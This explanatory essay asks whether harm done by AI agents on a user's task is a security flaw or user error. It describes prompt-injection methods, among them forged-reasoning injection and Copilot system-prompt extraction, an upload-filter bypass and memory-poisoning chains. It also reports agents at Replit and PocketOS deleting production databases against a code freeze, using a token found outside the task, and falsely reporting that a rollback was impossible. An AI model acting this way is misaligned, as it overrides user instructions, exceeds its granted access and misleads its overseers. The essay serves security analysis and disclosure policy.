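# When an AI agent does harm on a user's instruction: security vulnerability or user error?

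## What a vulnerability report is, and what "the user instructed it" can mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages for a user. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and office workers use them to handle mail, calendars and documents. In 2025 and 2026 security researchers reported many ways to make these agents run hostile code, leak private data or overwrite files. Vendors fixed some of these problems. In other cases they replied that the product had no flaw because the user had asked for the task, trusted the folder or approved the step.

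A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break the security policy the product ought to enforce. In a vulnerability report, usually private at first, a researcher describes such a weakness to the vendor, shows how to reproduce it and argues that it matters. A mail server's policy is rarely in doubt, since everyone agrees that a stranger without the password should not read the mailbox. An agent's policy is closer to "do what the user wants", and people can disagree in good faith about what the user wanted. Researchers and vendors also have interests in the outcome. Many of the researchers work for firms that sell security products, and a vendor that accepts a report takes on work, expense and some embarrassment.

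### How a request becomes an action

The model inside an agent only produces text. To use a tool, it outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software around the model carries out the operation, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software combines the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt. The model then either answers the user or requests a tool call. After each tool call, the software adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model answers the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a user who types a single sentence may set off many steps that she never described.

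Tool results, such as web pages, files and error messages, go into the same prompt as the user's request, but the software labels each piece with a role. Bolin lists the roles in Codex's initial prompt, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. Anthropic's interface returns tool results in a message with the user role, but in blocks marked as results.

These labels influence the model but don't guarantee that it will obey them. David C made this point for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by passing the visitor's text in a way that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model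 predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever solve this problem completely.

Prompt injection exploits the gap with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who uses a hidden line in a CV to tell the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

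Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested why the labels fail. They gave an agent command-line access and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload the file. The plain order succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except one small open model, which complied 26% of the time. When they added a passage in the style of the model's own private reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on all the models. In another test, they kept the forged argument but removed the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They conclude that models identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds, so a model can give a stranger's text the user's authority if it sounds like the user.

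*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models of the 2025 generation. Some attempts succeeded against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, giving way in 8.5% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 0.5%. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it, which bears on any later claim that the user accepted the result. Unlike real attackers, the contestants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. But an attacker who plants one text where thousands of agents will read it can succeed even at a low rate.

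Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two of Anthropic's 2026 models, reports improved robustness against indirect injection. But in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Late in 2026, the AI lab Reflection and other labs were sponsoring a large public bounty for indirect injections against working agents, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

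### The confused deputy

The question of who is to blame is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. He didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

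Although the user had explicitly instructed the compiler to do this, Hardy looked for the fault in the system. He considered having the compiler check file names against a list of forbidden places, but rejected the idea because the list would need constant revision and would block legitimate uses. The code had been correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy argued that the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write debugging output only to a file whose capability the user could give it.

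An agent's user is usually the victim, unlike Hardy's user, who harmed the operator, because the agent holds her authority while reading text from strangers. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but, in his view, not a language model. He advises them to use ordinary software checks outside the model to limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

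This weakens the common defence that prompt injection is a known limitation of the technology. If nobody can fix the model, that defence fairly answers a complaint about the model itself, but not a complaint that the vendor chose to give a confusable model free access to private files and an open network connection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, draws a similar distinction, noting that an injection that does little harm in a tightly confined agent could expose data in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

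### What happens to a report

*CVD in a Nutshell*, part of a guide from CERT/CC, a disclosure coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the normal sequence as discovery, reporting, validation, a fix, public notice, and installation of the fix on affected systems. Many vendors invite reports through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for vulnerability reports within a published scope, and hire a platform company to run it. Reports first go through triage, which Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes as a team at the platform trying to reproduce the flaw and checking whether it is in scope. HackerOne, another platform, reserves the label "triaged" in its *Report States* for a validated flaw that the vendor will fix and that everyone should treat as live until then.

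Users do best when the vendor fixes the flaw and the flaw receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, the entry feeds a national database, which feeds scanning tools that alert the people who run the affected systems. A vendor can also fix the flaw silently, changing the code without mentioning the weakness. Some vendors do this because they think an explanation would show attackers how to exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers* argues that attackers can study the changed program anyway, so silence mainly deprives defenders of information. CERT/CC also warns that administrators are far less likely to install a fix when they do not know what it is for. This matters less for a product that updates itself, but a user whose data leaked before a silent update still has no reason to check for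 a leak.

The label "informative" causes the most confusion. At HackerOne it means that a report contains valid information but requires no action, and vendors often use it for reports out of scope, issues they have already disclosed, or risks they accept. It does not mean that the researcher was wrong. HackerOne marks reports without a valid, reproducible issue as "not applicable", and the researcher loses reputation points for them. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, has a similar label, "informational", but its guides classify it differently. *Understanding substates*, written for researchers, lists these reports as valid but rejected, while *Assigning Submission Statuses*, written for customers, lists them as accepted.

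Bugcrowd used to call the same outcome "won't fix". Bugcrowd's *The Informational Revolution* says the term changed because, for legal or compliance purposes, "won't fix" can imply that something is broken and that the customer has chosen not to fix it. Some customers wanted a term that also covered features working as designed. The older term was more useful to the public because it at least disclosed a decision not to fix something. Under either name, the product usually stays the same, and users hear about the problem only if the researcher publishes.

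A vendor may also reply that the attack lies outside its threat model, its statement of which attackers and situations the product should withstand. The vendor can accept every technical fact in the report and still give this reply. Users must then guard against the attack themselves, which is reasonable if they know they have to. Vendors differ widely in how they set and publish these limits.

### One leaked key, four sets of facts

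Suppose a developer downloads a project from the internet and asks her agent to set it up. Her computer holds a private key, a file that proves her identity to her employer's servers. By the end of the session, a stranger has a copy of the key.

She might have told the agent to put the key in the project folder and publish the folder. The leak is then a requested action, meaning a harmful action that the user explicitly asked for. The case for a flaw is weakest here, because the agent followed its owner's instructions and the files were hers to publish. A warning would have been good design, but leaving it out breaks no policy. If the vendor had promised that the agent would never upload keys, however, the researcher could point to a control that failed, and the user's instruction would not excuse the failure.

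In another case, the user gives no such order and asks only for a working project. The installation fails because it lacks access to her employer's server, so the agent copies the key into the project's settings and publishes them to run a test. This is an inferred action, meaning one the agent chose by itself while doing the user's task, with no attacker involved. "The user instructed it" is true only of the task, not of copying and publishing the key. A security team can still answer that nobody broke in, and send the report to the engineers who handle ordinary bugs. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges harm of this kind, where a benign request is carried out in a way the user did not intend, but its brief is mainly about attacks. The researcher has a stronger case if the agent had to cross a security boundary to reach the key. A security boundary is a point that data or commands should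 not cross without permission, and whose failure the vendor treats as a flaw. If the product was supposed to confine the agent to the project folder and the agent read a key outside it, the confinement failed, and an attacker could exploit the same flaw.

In a third version, the project's author has planted text in the instructions file that causes the agent to send him the key. The leak is a steered action, one that an attacker's text caused while the agent was doing the user's task. The report now has everything Hall (2026) asks of a good report in *The Rise of Agentic App Violations*: attacker-controlled input, a tool the attacker misused, a permission boundary that should have stopped it, and a demonstrable result. Hall writes for 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty and sells AI security testing, so his firm gains when such reports count. His criteria are still sensible, because they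 shift attention from whether someone fooled the model to what the product then allowed. The user did choose to open a stranger's project, which is the vendor's best reply, but opening it was the whole task, and anyone would begin by reading the instructions file.

In a close but harder variant, the planted material is a program that the normal installation runs, with no message to the model. Willison (2026) discusses what he calls a "confused environment" attack, in which, as a reader pointed out to him, the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A developer who installed such a project by hand would have lost her key too, and the vendor can fairly ask why the agent should do better. The researcher has to show that the agent made matters worse, for instance by running the program without asking or before the developer could inspect it.

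In the fourth version, the attacker's text is still there, but the user has also clicked yes on a prompt. It may be a trust prompt, which a coding tool shows once, when she opens a folder, to check whether she trusts its contents. Or it may be an approval prompt, which an agent shows before a particular action. The vendor now calls the leak an authorised action, meaning that the user permitted it by installing, configuring, trusting or approving something. A leak can be both steered and authorised. How far the click helps the vendor depends on what the user could see. If the prompt named the key and the address it would go to, she made an informed choice, though perhaps a foolish one. If it was a general question about a folder, the two sides can argue over how much her approval covers. If it described some harmless step, it is hard to see what she agreed to. Hall warns against relying on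 an approval screen that hides the details that matter, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that prompts which people click through may create "the illusion of oversight".

### What hangs on the label

In all four versions the developer must cancel the key, issue a new one and find out whether anyone has used the old one. The label mostly affects other people. If the vendor accepts the leak as a vulnerability, its engineers have a reason to change the product and its customers may get a public warning. If the vendor calls it user error, the next developer runs the same software without a warning. The researcher also has a stake, because HackerOne gives seven reputation points for a resolved report and none for one closed as "informative", and a programme's bounty normally depends on the vendor accepting the flaw.

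Whoever suffers the loss tends to bear it. A triage decision does not settle legal liability, which depends on contracts and statutes, but a user who wants compensation starts from a worse position when the vendor's own security team has recorded no flaw. The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share, and says that potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants. This is true, but the Forum is an association of developers, who benefit from sharing responsibility with users. Users can keep keys away from an agent, as Willison advises, but only the vendor can change what the agent is allowed to access by default and what its prompts disclose.

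## What vendors' written rules accept and refuse

The people who triage a report about an agent work from the vendor's published policy, which may be a bug bounty page, a threat model or a file kept with the source code. The policy lists the products researchers may test and the findings the vendor will not consider. Many AI companies have no such policy, and most that have one don't mention AI in it.

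### A count of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products, taken from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market analysis firm. They searched for each company's policy on bounty platforms, on the web and in the standard file where websites post security contacts. They found 168 documents, 48 of which mention AI vulnerabilities, and sorted 422 passages from those 48 by theme. To check the sorting, two of the researchers separately coded the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

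Ninety-six of the companies, or 36%, have no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address. Another 40% pay for valid reports, 16% accept them without paying, and the rest give only a contact address. Of all the companies, 18% mention AI security. Among those that make models, 48% mention it and only 8% have no reporting channel.

Piao and colleagues report that 71% of the policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it. That is ten of fourteen policies, so fewer than 4% of the 264 companies say in writing that they want such reports. The paper doesn't list the ten, but they probably include several model makers, who account for 59% of all mentions of attacks on models.

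When vendors define a flaw by the damage it does, such as access to someone else's data, they accept it 91% of the time. When they define it by a technique or a type of bad output, acceptance varies much more, and only three of eleven policies accept jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules. The same event can fit both definitions. If a prompt injection makes an agent email the contents of an inbox to a stranger, that is also unauthorised access to data, and a researcher is better off reporting it as such. The most common reason for refusal supports this, since eight vendors said the reporter had shown no real impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and two said they had no way to patch the problem.

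Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three types. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain how they treat AI reports, but only nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and give guidance. The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but no terms about AI. The remaining 103 are labelled "restrictive", which is slightly unfair because 96 of them have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. Silent vendors don't necessarily refuse AI reports either. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has no AI terms in its policy but has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.

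The data end in August 2025 and leave out private bounty programmes, whose terms only invited researchers can see. Gartner's lists also favour large companies, and the researchers' first look at smaller companies suggests that those have even less in writing. Some dates look doubtful. The paper dates the earliest acceptance of prompt injection, by the software company Asana, to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another, and the term was hardly in use then. The study's main limit for disputes about user error is that it counts prompt injection as one item, whether the user typed the hostile text or a stranger planted it. It also has no category for an agent that does harm without an attacker. Those distinctions appear only in the wording of individual policies.

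### Where the defect lives

Open WebUI is a program that organisations install on their own servers to give people a chat interface to language models. In *Agentic Application Risks*, its developers say they judge a report by "where the defect lives, not who triggered it". They refuse reports in which the whole impact is that someone persuaded an agent to misuse a tool it already had permission to use. They argue that anyone can steer an agent with a crafted prompt, a poisoned document or a deceptive web page, and that no change to Open WebUI's code can prevent this. They accept a report if the attack reaches a fault in their own code or controls, such as a missing access check.

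Suppose Open WebUI ships a document search tool that should return only files the current user may see, but a programmer forgot to add the permission check. A hidden instruction in a web page makes the agent search for salaries, and the tool returns a colleague's file. Open WebUI would accept this report because the missing check is the defect, and the hidden instruction only exposed it. It would also accept the report if the user had asked for the file herself or the agent had looked for it unprompted. The advantage of this test is that nobody has to work out what the user wanted or how far she is to blame.

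Suppose one tool reads the user's private notes, another opens any web address the agent gives it, and neither requires the user's approval. A hostile page leads the agent to read the notes and then open an address on the attacker's server with the text of the notes attached. Both tools worked as designed. Open WebUI would call this agentic risk and leave it out of scope "however creative or expensive the outcome is". The researcher would reply that the design is the mistake, because nobody should combine those two abilities without a check between them.

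The test cannot settle their disagreement, because it takes the vendor's design as the standard and they disagree about that design. Open WebUI's developers write that the intended behaviour of their own tools can be checked against the code, but code shows what a tool does, which may differ from what its designers meant. If nobody at Open WebUI ever considered that private notes could be sent out in a web address, either side could claim that the designers' intention supports its view. Hardy's compiler raises the same difficulty, since it too worked as designed and Hardy still found a fault in the system.

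Open WebUI can reasonably reply that it leaves tools off by default for everyone except administrators, and warns administrators that giving a user this permission amounts to giving her command-line access to the server. An administrator who ignores the warning has little reason to complain. The reply is less convincing when an employee who never saw the warning loses her notes. Open WebUI also stresses that an agent cannot exceed the privileges of the user it acts for. That protects her colleagues from her agent, but it does little for her when a stranger directs the agent, because the agent can read her files.

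OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and runs commands on the user's computer. Its *Security Policy* treats anyone who has passed authentication as a trusted operator. If an operator tells the agent to write a file somewhere on the machine and it does, the policy doesn't count that as a vulnerability. Prompt injection alone doesn't count either. The reporter has to show that the attack also got past a boundary. The boundaries the policy lists are authentication, limits on tools, command approvals and the sandbox, which isolates commands from the rest of the machine.

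This is close to David C's advice to rely on checks outside the model, but OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default. It also rejects reports that show only that commands ran directly on the machine while the sandbox was off. If a user never changes the settings, an attack therefore has one fewer boundary to break. Command approvals remain, since OpenClaw states on its trust page that it blocks unlisted commands by default and asks the user. But its policy describes approvals both as a source of security boundaries and as guardrails against accidental commands. The two descriptions are compatible if approvals are meant to stop a fooled model but not a hostile fellow operator, though OpenClaw doesn't explain this.

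On the same trust page, OpenClaw says that "Nothing is out of scope", which is hard to reconcile with the policy's long list of exclusions. The statement introduces a list of products, services and people, so it probably means that researchers can report problems in any component, while the exclusions concern kinds of finding. A researcher who had read only the trust page would still expect OpenClaw to consider a report of indirect injection, because the page lists that attack as a documented risk. The policy is also strict for practical reasons. OpenClaw has no budget for bounties, and its maintainers complain about the volume of reports from automated scanners and AI tools.

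### Who was harmed

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection "Critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click once or more, the rating drops one step to "Important". Microsoft thus still counts the flaw as a vulnerability and treats the click as something that makes the attack harder, while other vendors tend to treat a click as permission.

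The conditions for payment are narrower. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its AI assistant, typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, for leaking the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), or for an attack that needs "extensive or unlikely user actions". Microsoft also excludes types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether it is. It normally pays up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's response and up to $30,000 for injecting code. For the business version, Microsoft also excludes agents that users themselves built insecurely.

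In at least one case, Microsoft went further than its severity classification. In August 2025 the security firm Tenable reported to Microsoft that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, the code editor's trust prompt, should mitigate it. The severity classification does not exclude flaws on that ground. The closest written rule is the bounty's exclusion for flaws based on "user configuration or action", but that rule covers payment, not whether a flaw is a security issue.

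OpenAI used to exclude all problems with its models from its bounty, arguing that they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted by Piao and colleagues). In March 2026 it opened a separate safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time.

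That threshold keeps the triage team from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an injection that seldom works can still do damage when many agents read it. The forged-reasoning attacks that Ye and colleagues tested would have met the threshold, but the plain versions would not have.

OpenAI also invites reports of an agent that performs "some potentially harmful action not listed above", if the harm is plausible and material. The clause applies even if no attacker is involved. Read literally, it covers an agent that wrecks a user's files through its own bad judgement, so it is the most generous of these vendors' provisions for inferred actions. SecurityWeek describes the programme as rewarding reports of design or implementation issues that lead to material harm, whereas Open WebUI's test excludes design issues. An accepted report may lead to less than it would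 elsewhere, though, because OpenAI's teams can move reports between the safety and security programmes, and the announcement contains no promise of a CVE or a public warning for those that stay on the safety side.

In August 2025, Piao and colleagues found that Google also kept a separate channel, its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, because abuse risks "are often inherent to product features". Google refused reports of jailbreaks because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. It accepted reports of attempts to extract a model, whose inner workings are Google's intellectual property. Google keeps a separate page of known issues for Antigravity, its coding tool.

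Anthropic's security page for Claude Code, its coding agent, is mainly advice to users. The September 2025 version makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. It links to Anthropic's HackerOne programme but does not list which findings the company accepts or refuses. It does set one firm boundary: without explicit permission, Claude Code can write only inside the folder where the user started it, though it may read files elsewhere on the machine. The page also describes a trust prompt for new projects, which does not appear when the tool runs without a person present. The meaning of this prompt became the central issue in the TrustFall dispute.

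The table compares the six vendors on the four kinds of action. "Silent" means the vendor's page has no rule on that kind of action. Google's row is based on the wording that Piao and colleagues quote.

| Vendor | Requested | Inferred | Steered | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Silent, but applies its defect test whoever triggered the action | Refuses, unless its own code or controls failed | Refuses, unless its own code or controls failed | Refuses misuse within granted permissions, even if the agent talked a person into approving it |
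| OpenClaw | Refuses, unless the action bypassed a boundary | Silent | Refuses, unless the attack bypassed a boundary | Trusts installed plugins; refuses complaints about risky settings that the user enabled |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Silent | Silent on reports; tells users to review commands | Silent on reports; describes safeguards | Makes users responsible for reviewing what they approve |
| OpenAI (safety bounty) | Silent | Accepts, if the harm is plausible and material | Accepts, if the attack works at least half the time | Silent |
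| Google (August 2025) | Refuses jailbreaks confined to the user's own session | No rule quoted | No rule quoted | No rule quoted |
| Microsoft | Silent | Silent | Accepts, if the attacker reaches another user's data or privileges | Lowers the severity if the victim must click; may not pay if she must do something unlikely |

Most of the vendors wrote their rules with an attacker in mind, so few of the rules cover actions that an agent infers it should take. Of these vendors, only OpenAI has a rule that would support a user whose agent deletes her files on its own initiative.

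Vendors' rules on steered actions differ partly according to what each vendor supplies. Microsoft and OpenAI run the agents themselves and choose their tools. Open WebUI and OpenClaw publish software, and the people who install it pick the model and the permissions, so it is fair for them to carry more of the risk. But some problems could then be nobody's responsibility. Microsoft asks researchers to send weaknesses in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, whose safety bounty covers hijacked agents mainly in OpenAI's own products. An injection that works in Copilot because of the underlying model might fit neither programme. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward such reports or tell researchers which model they use and where to send them.

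### John Russell's four Copilot reports

In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell publicly challenged Microsoft's criterion by publishing an account of four reports about Copilot that the company had closed. According to a summary on the blog of TecnetOne, a technology company, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. He had also got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as plain text, and Copilot could then rebuild the file inside the session. Finally, he had run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses. TecnetOne lists these as three items, so direct and indirect injection were presumably separate reports.

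Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave Russell no unauthorised data or privileges. The security blog HackingPassion quotes the company as saying that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

The system prompt finding is the easiest to classify, because Microsoft states in its severity classification that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, and excludes it on the bounty page too. That page's revision history shows no change to the exclusions after September 2025, so Microsoft did not add the rule to reject Russell's findings. Running commands did not qualify because they ran in an isolated environment, which exists so that code can run there without harm. Russell would have needed to escape that environment or reach another customer's data from inside it.

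The upload filter bypass is harder to classify. Microsoft meant the filter to block certain files, and Russell uploaded one anyway. Under Open WebUI's test, a researcher could argue that this is a defect, since a control did something its makers did not intend. Under Microsoft's test, he has to say who was harmed, and the bypass affected only the person who uploaded the file. Whether that should settle the question depends on the filter's purpose. If it protects Microsoft's servers from dangerous files, the bypass deserves attention even before anyone has built an attack that uses it. If it only blocks formats that Copilot handles badly, Russell found an ordinary bug.

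Other researchers disagreed about whether these were flaws. Some told Russell that he had merely run into the known limit of language models that makes prompt injection possible. He answered that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, refused the same inputs, so the fault lay in Microsoft's checks. His comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could do better, but it doesn't show that the weaknesses were harmful, and Microsoft based its refusal on the lack of harm.

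Another commenter described a Word document with an invisible instruction that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. That example supports Russell's argument more, because a stranger wrote the instruction and the reader was harmed. It also shows that Microsoft's phrase "the user's own session" is imprecise. That is a good reason to dismiss a report when the user is the attacker, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim, and the damage happens in her own session. This matters little in Russell's case, since his injections revealed only Microsoft's instructions to its own product.

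OWASP's guidance on system prompts, which TecnetOne cites, partly supports Microsoft. OWASP holds that disclosing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, partly because attackers can infer a model's rules just by talking to it. The risk arises when a vendor puts secrets in the prompt or relies on it to enforce security. TecnetOne does not report any secrets among what Russell extracted.

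Microsoft does act on Copilot flaws when the victim is someone other than the attacker. In the same month it patched Reprompt, an attack in which the victim clicked a link and the attacker's server fed Copilot follow-up instructions. According to Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot's protections against leaks applied only to the first request. HackingPassion lists conversation history, location and recently opened files among the data at risk. The attack closely fits the "Important" rating because it put another person's data at risk and required a single click.

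Microsoft also fixed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security firm Varonis and covered in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The third part of the chain was an indirect injection. When Copilot summarised a web page, the page could plant the attacker's instructions in the victim's permanent memory store, where they remained even after a password change. Varonis notified Microsoft in December 2025, the month before Russell published his account.

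So a vendor can reject or accept a report of the same weakness depending on how complete an attack the researcher demonstrates. The disclosure timeline in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, is an early example. On 17 January 2024 the blog's author reported that Copilot was open to a technique for hiding data in invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the ticket the next day as low severity. He objected that the technique would matter as part of a longer attack, but got no answer. On 10 February he filed a new ticket with a complete attack that stole sales data, and Microsoft opened a case three days later.

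This approach protects engineers from a flood of theoretical complaints. It also means that Microsoft may learn of a weakness and leave it unfixed until somebody, who may be an attacker rather than a researcher, builds a working exploit. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that it was not changing its criteria for deciding when a flaw requires a fix, while warning customers to expect more urgent updates as flaws are discovered faster.

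## Agents that destroy data while doing the user's own task

When an agent destroys data on its own initiative, no attacker or hostile text is involved. The person who lost the data usually complains in public rather than filing a vulnerability report, and the vendor responds in public too.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing it to an agent, and it hosts the finished programs and their databases. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application there. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the software should change for the time being. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held the live data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues,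 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

The agent then wrote that Lemkin could not restore the database, but Lemkin said in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. The agent also wrote, in a much-quoted apology, that it had "panicked". Such messages are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model prompted to explain its actions generates a plausible account from the text in its context, and the agent's statement about the rollback was false.

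Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days after Lemkin's first post about the deletion. He called it "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and offered a refund. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live system (Fortune, 2025). Masad did not blame Lemkin, though a headline in The Stack, a technology news site, attributed the deletion to him. That seems harsh, because Replit began to separate the two databases automatically only after the deletion, so Lemkin had been working with the setup the product gave him.

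The planning-only mode matters most for the argument about vulnerabilities because it withholds the tools for changing anything, so it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the model could fail to follow.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud hosting service. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

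The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The volume the agent deleted turned out to hold production data, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

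Crane mainly blames two companies. He accuses Cursor of advertising guardrails that failed, and Railway of accepting a deletion without confirmation, issuing tokens that are too powerful and storing backups beside the original data. He leaves Anthropic's responsibility for the model to a later article. Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession" that it had broken its rules, but the safety rule it quoted at greatest length concerned git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and did not mention databases. Better wording might not have helped, since Crane argues that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

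In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the request was authenticated and that Railway's interface carried it out as it would a request from any script. This is close to arguing that the user authorised the deletion. But he also conceded that customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletion through the programming interface was immediate. Tom's Hardware read the reply as an admission of some culpability. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both methods, and its changelog, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), gives the incident as the reason.

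Crane says that every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, though the token page did not make the choice obvious. According to The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing production domains could also delete production volumes. PocketOS could therefore have chosen a more limited token, as Railway says, but this might not have saved the database.

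Other commentators put more of the blame on PocketOS. The Daily WTF argues that anyone with such a key should keep it where neither a junior developer nor an agent can find it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane did not knowingly make that decision, since he had no idea what the token could do. But he left a working credential within the agent's reach, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

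Replit supplied the agent, the workspace and the database, so its chief executive could accept the blame and order the repair. In the PocketOS case, the makers of the model, the coding tool and the hosting service shared responsibility with the customer. Crane says he has contacted lawyers, but who pays for lost data depends on contracts and product law, not on bug bounties.

Railway's assurances about its own products also warrant some caution. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user's review. But in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that this agent had deleted his database after he asked it to analyse a connection error. He marked the question as solved himself, and Railway did not reply publicly, so the report remains unconfirmed.

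Similar reports continued in 2026. In *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, Landymore (2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells data security and so benefits from a high count.

### Whether a vulnerability needs an attacker

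Both deletions are recorded as incidents. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit case as number 1152, and its *Railway API* page lists PocketOS as number 1469. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI events, classifies the case as an incident because the agent's decision directly harmed the company and its customers.

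Registers like these record whether harm occurred, whereas vulnerability programmes mostly assess what an attacker could exploit. Lemkin's case involved no attacker. The agent already had access to the database, and the data was his own.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, excluding cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue pages, where developers report ordinary bugs, and only 11 came from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers chose which sources to search, so these figures don't measure how often agents destroy data, but they do suggest that users mostly treat such losses as bugs.

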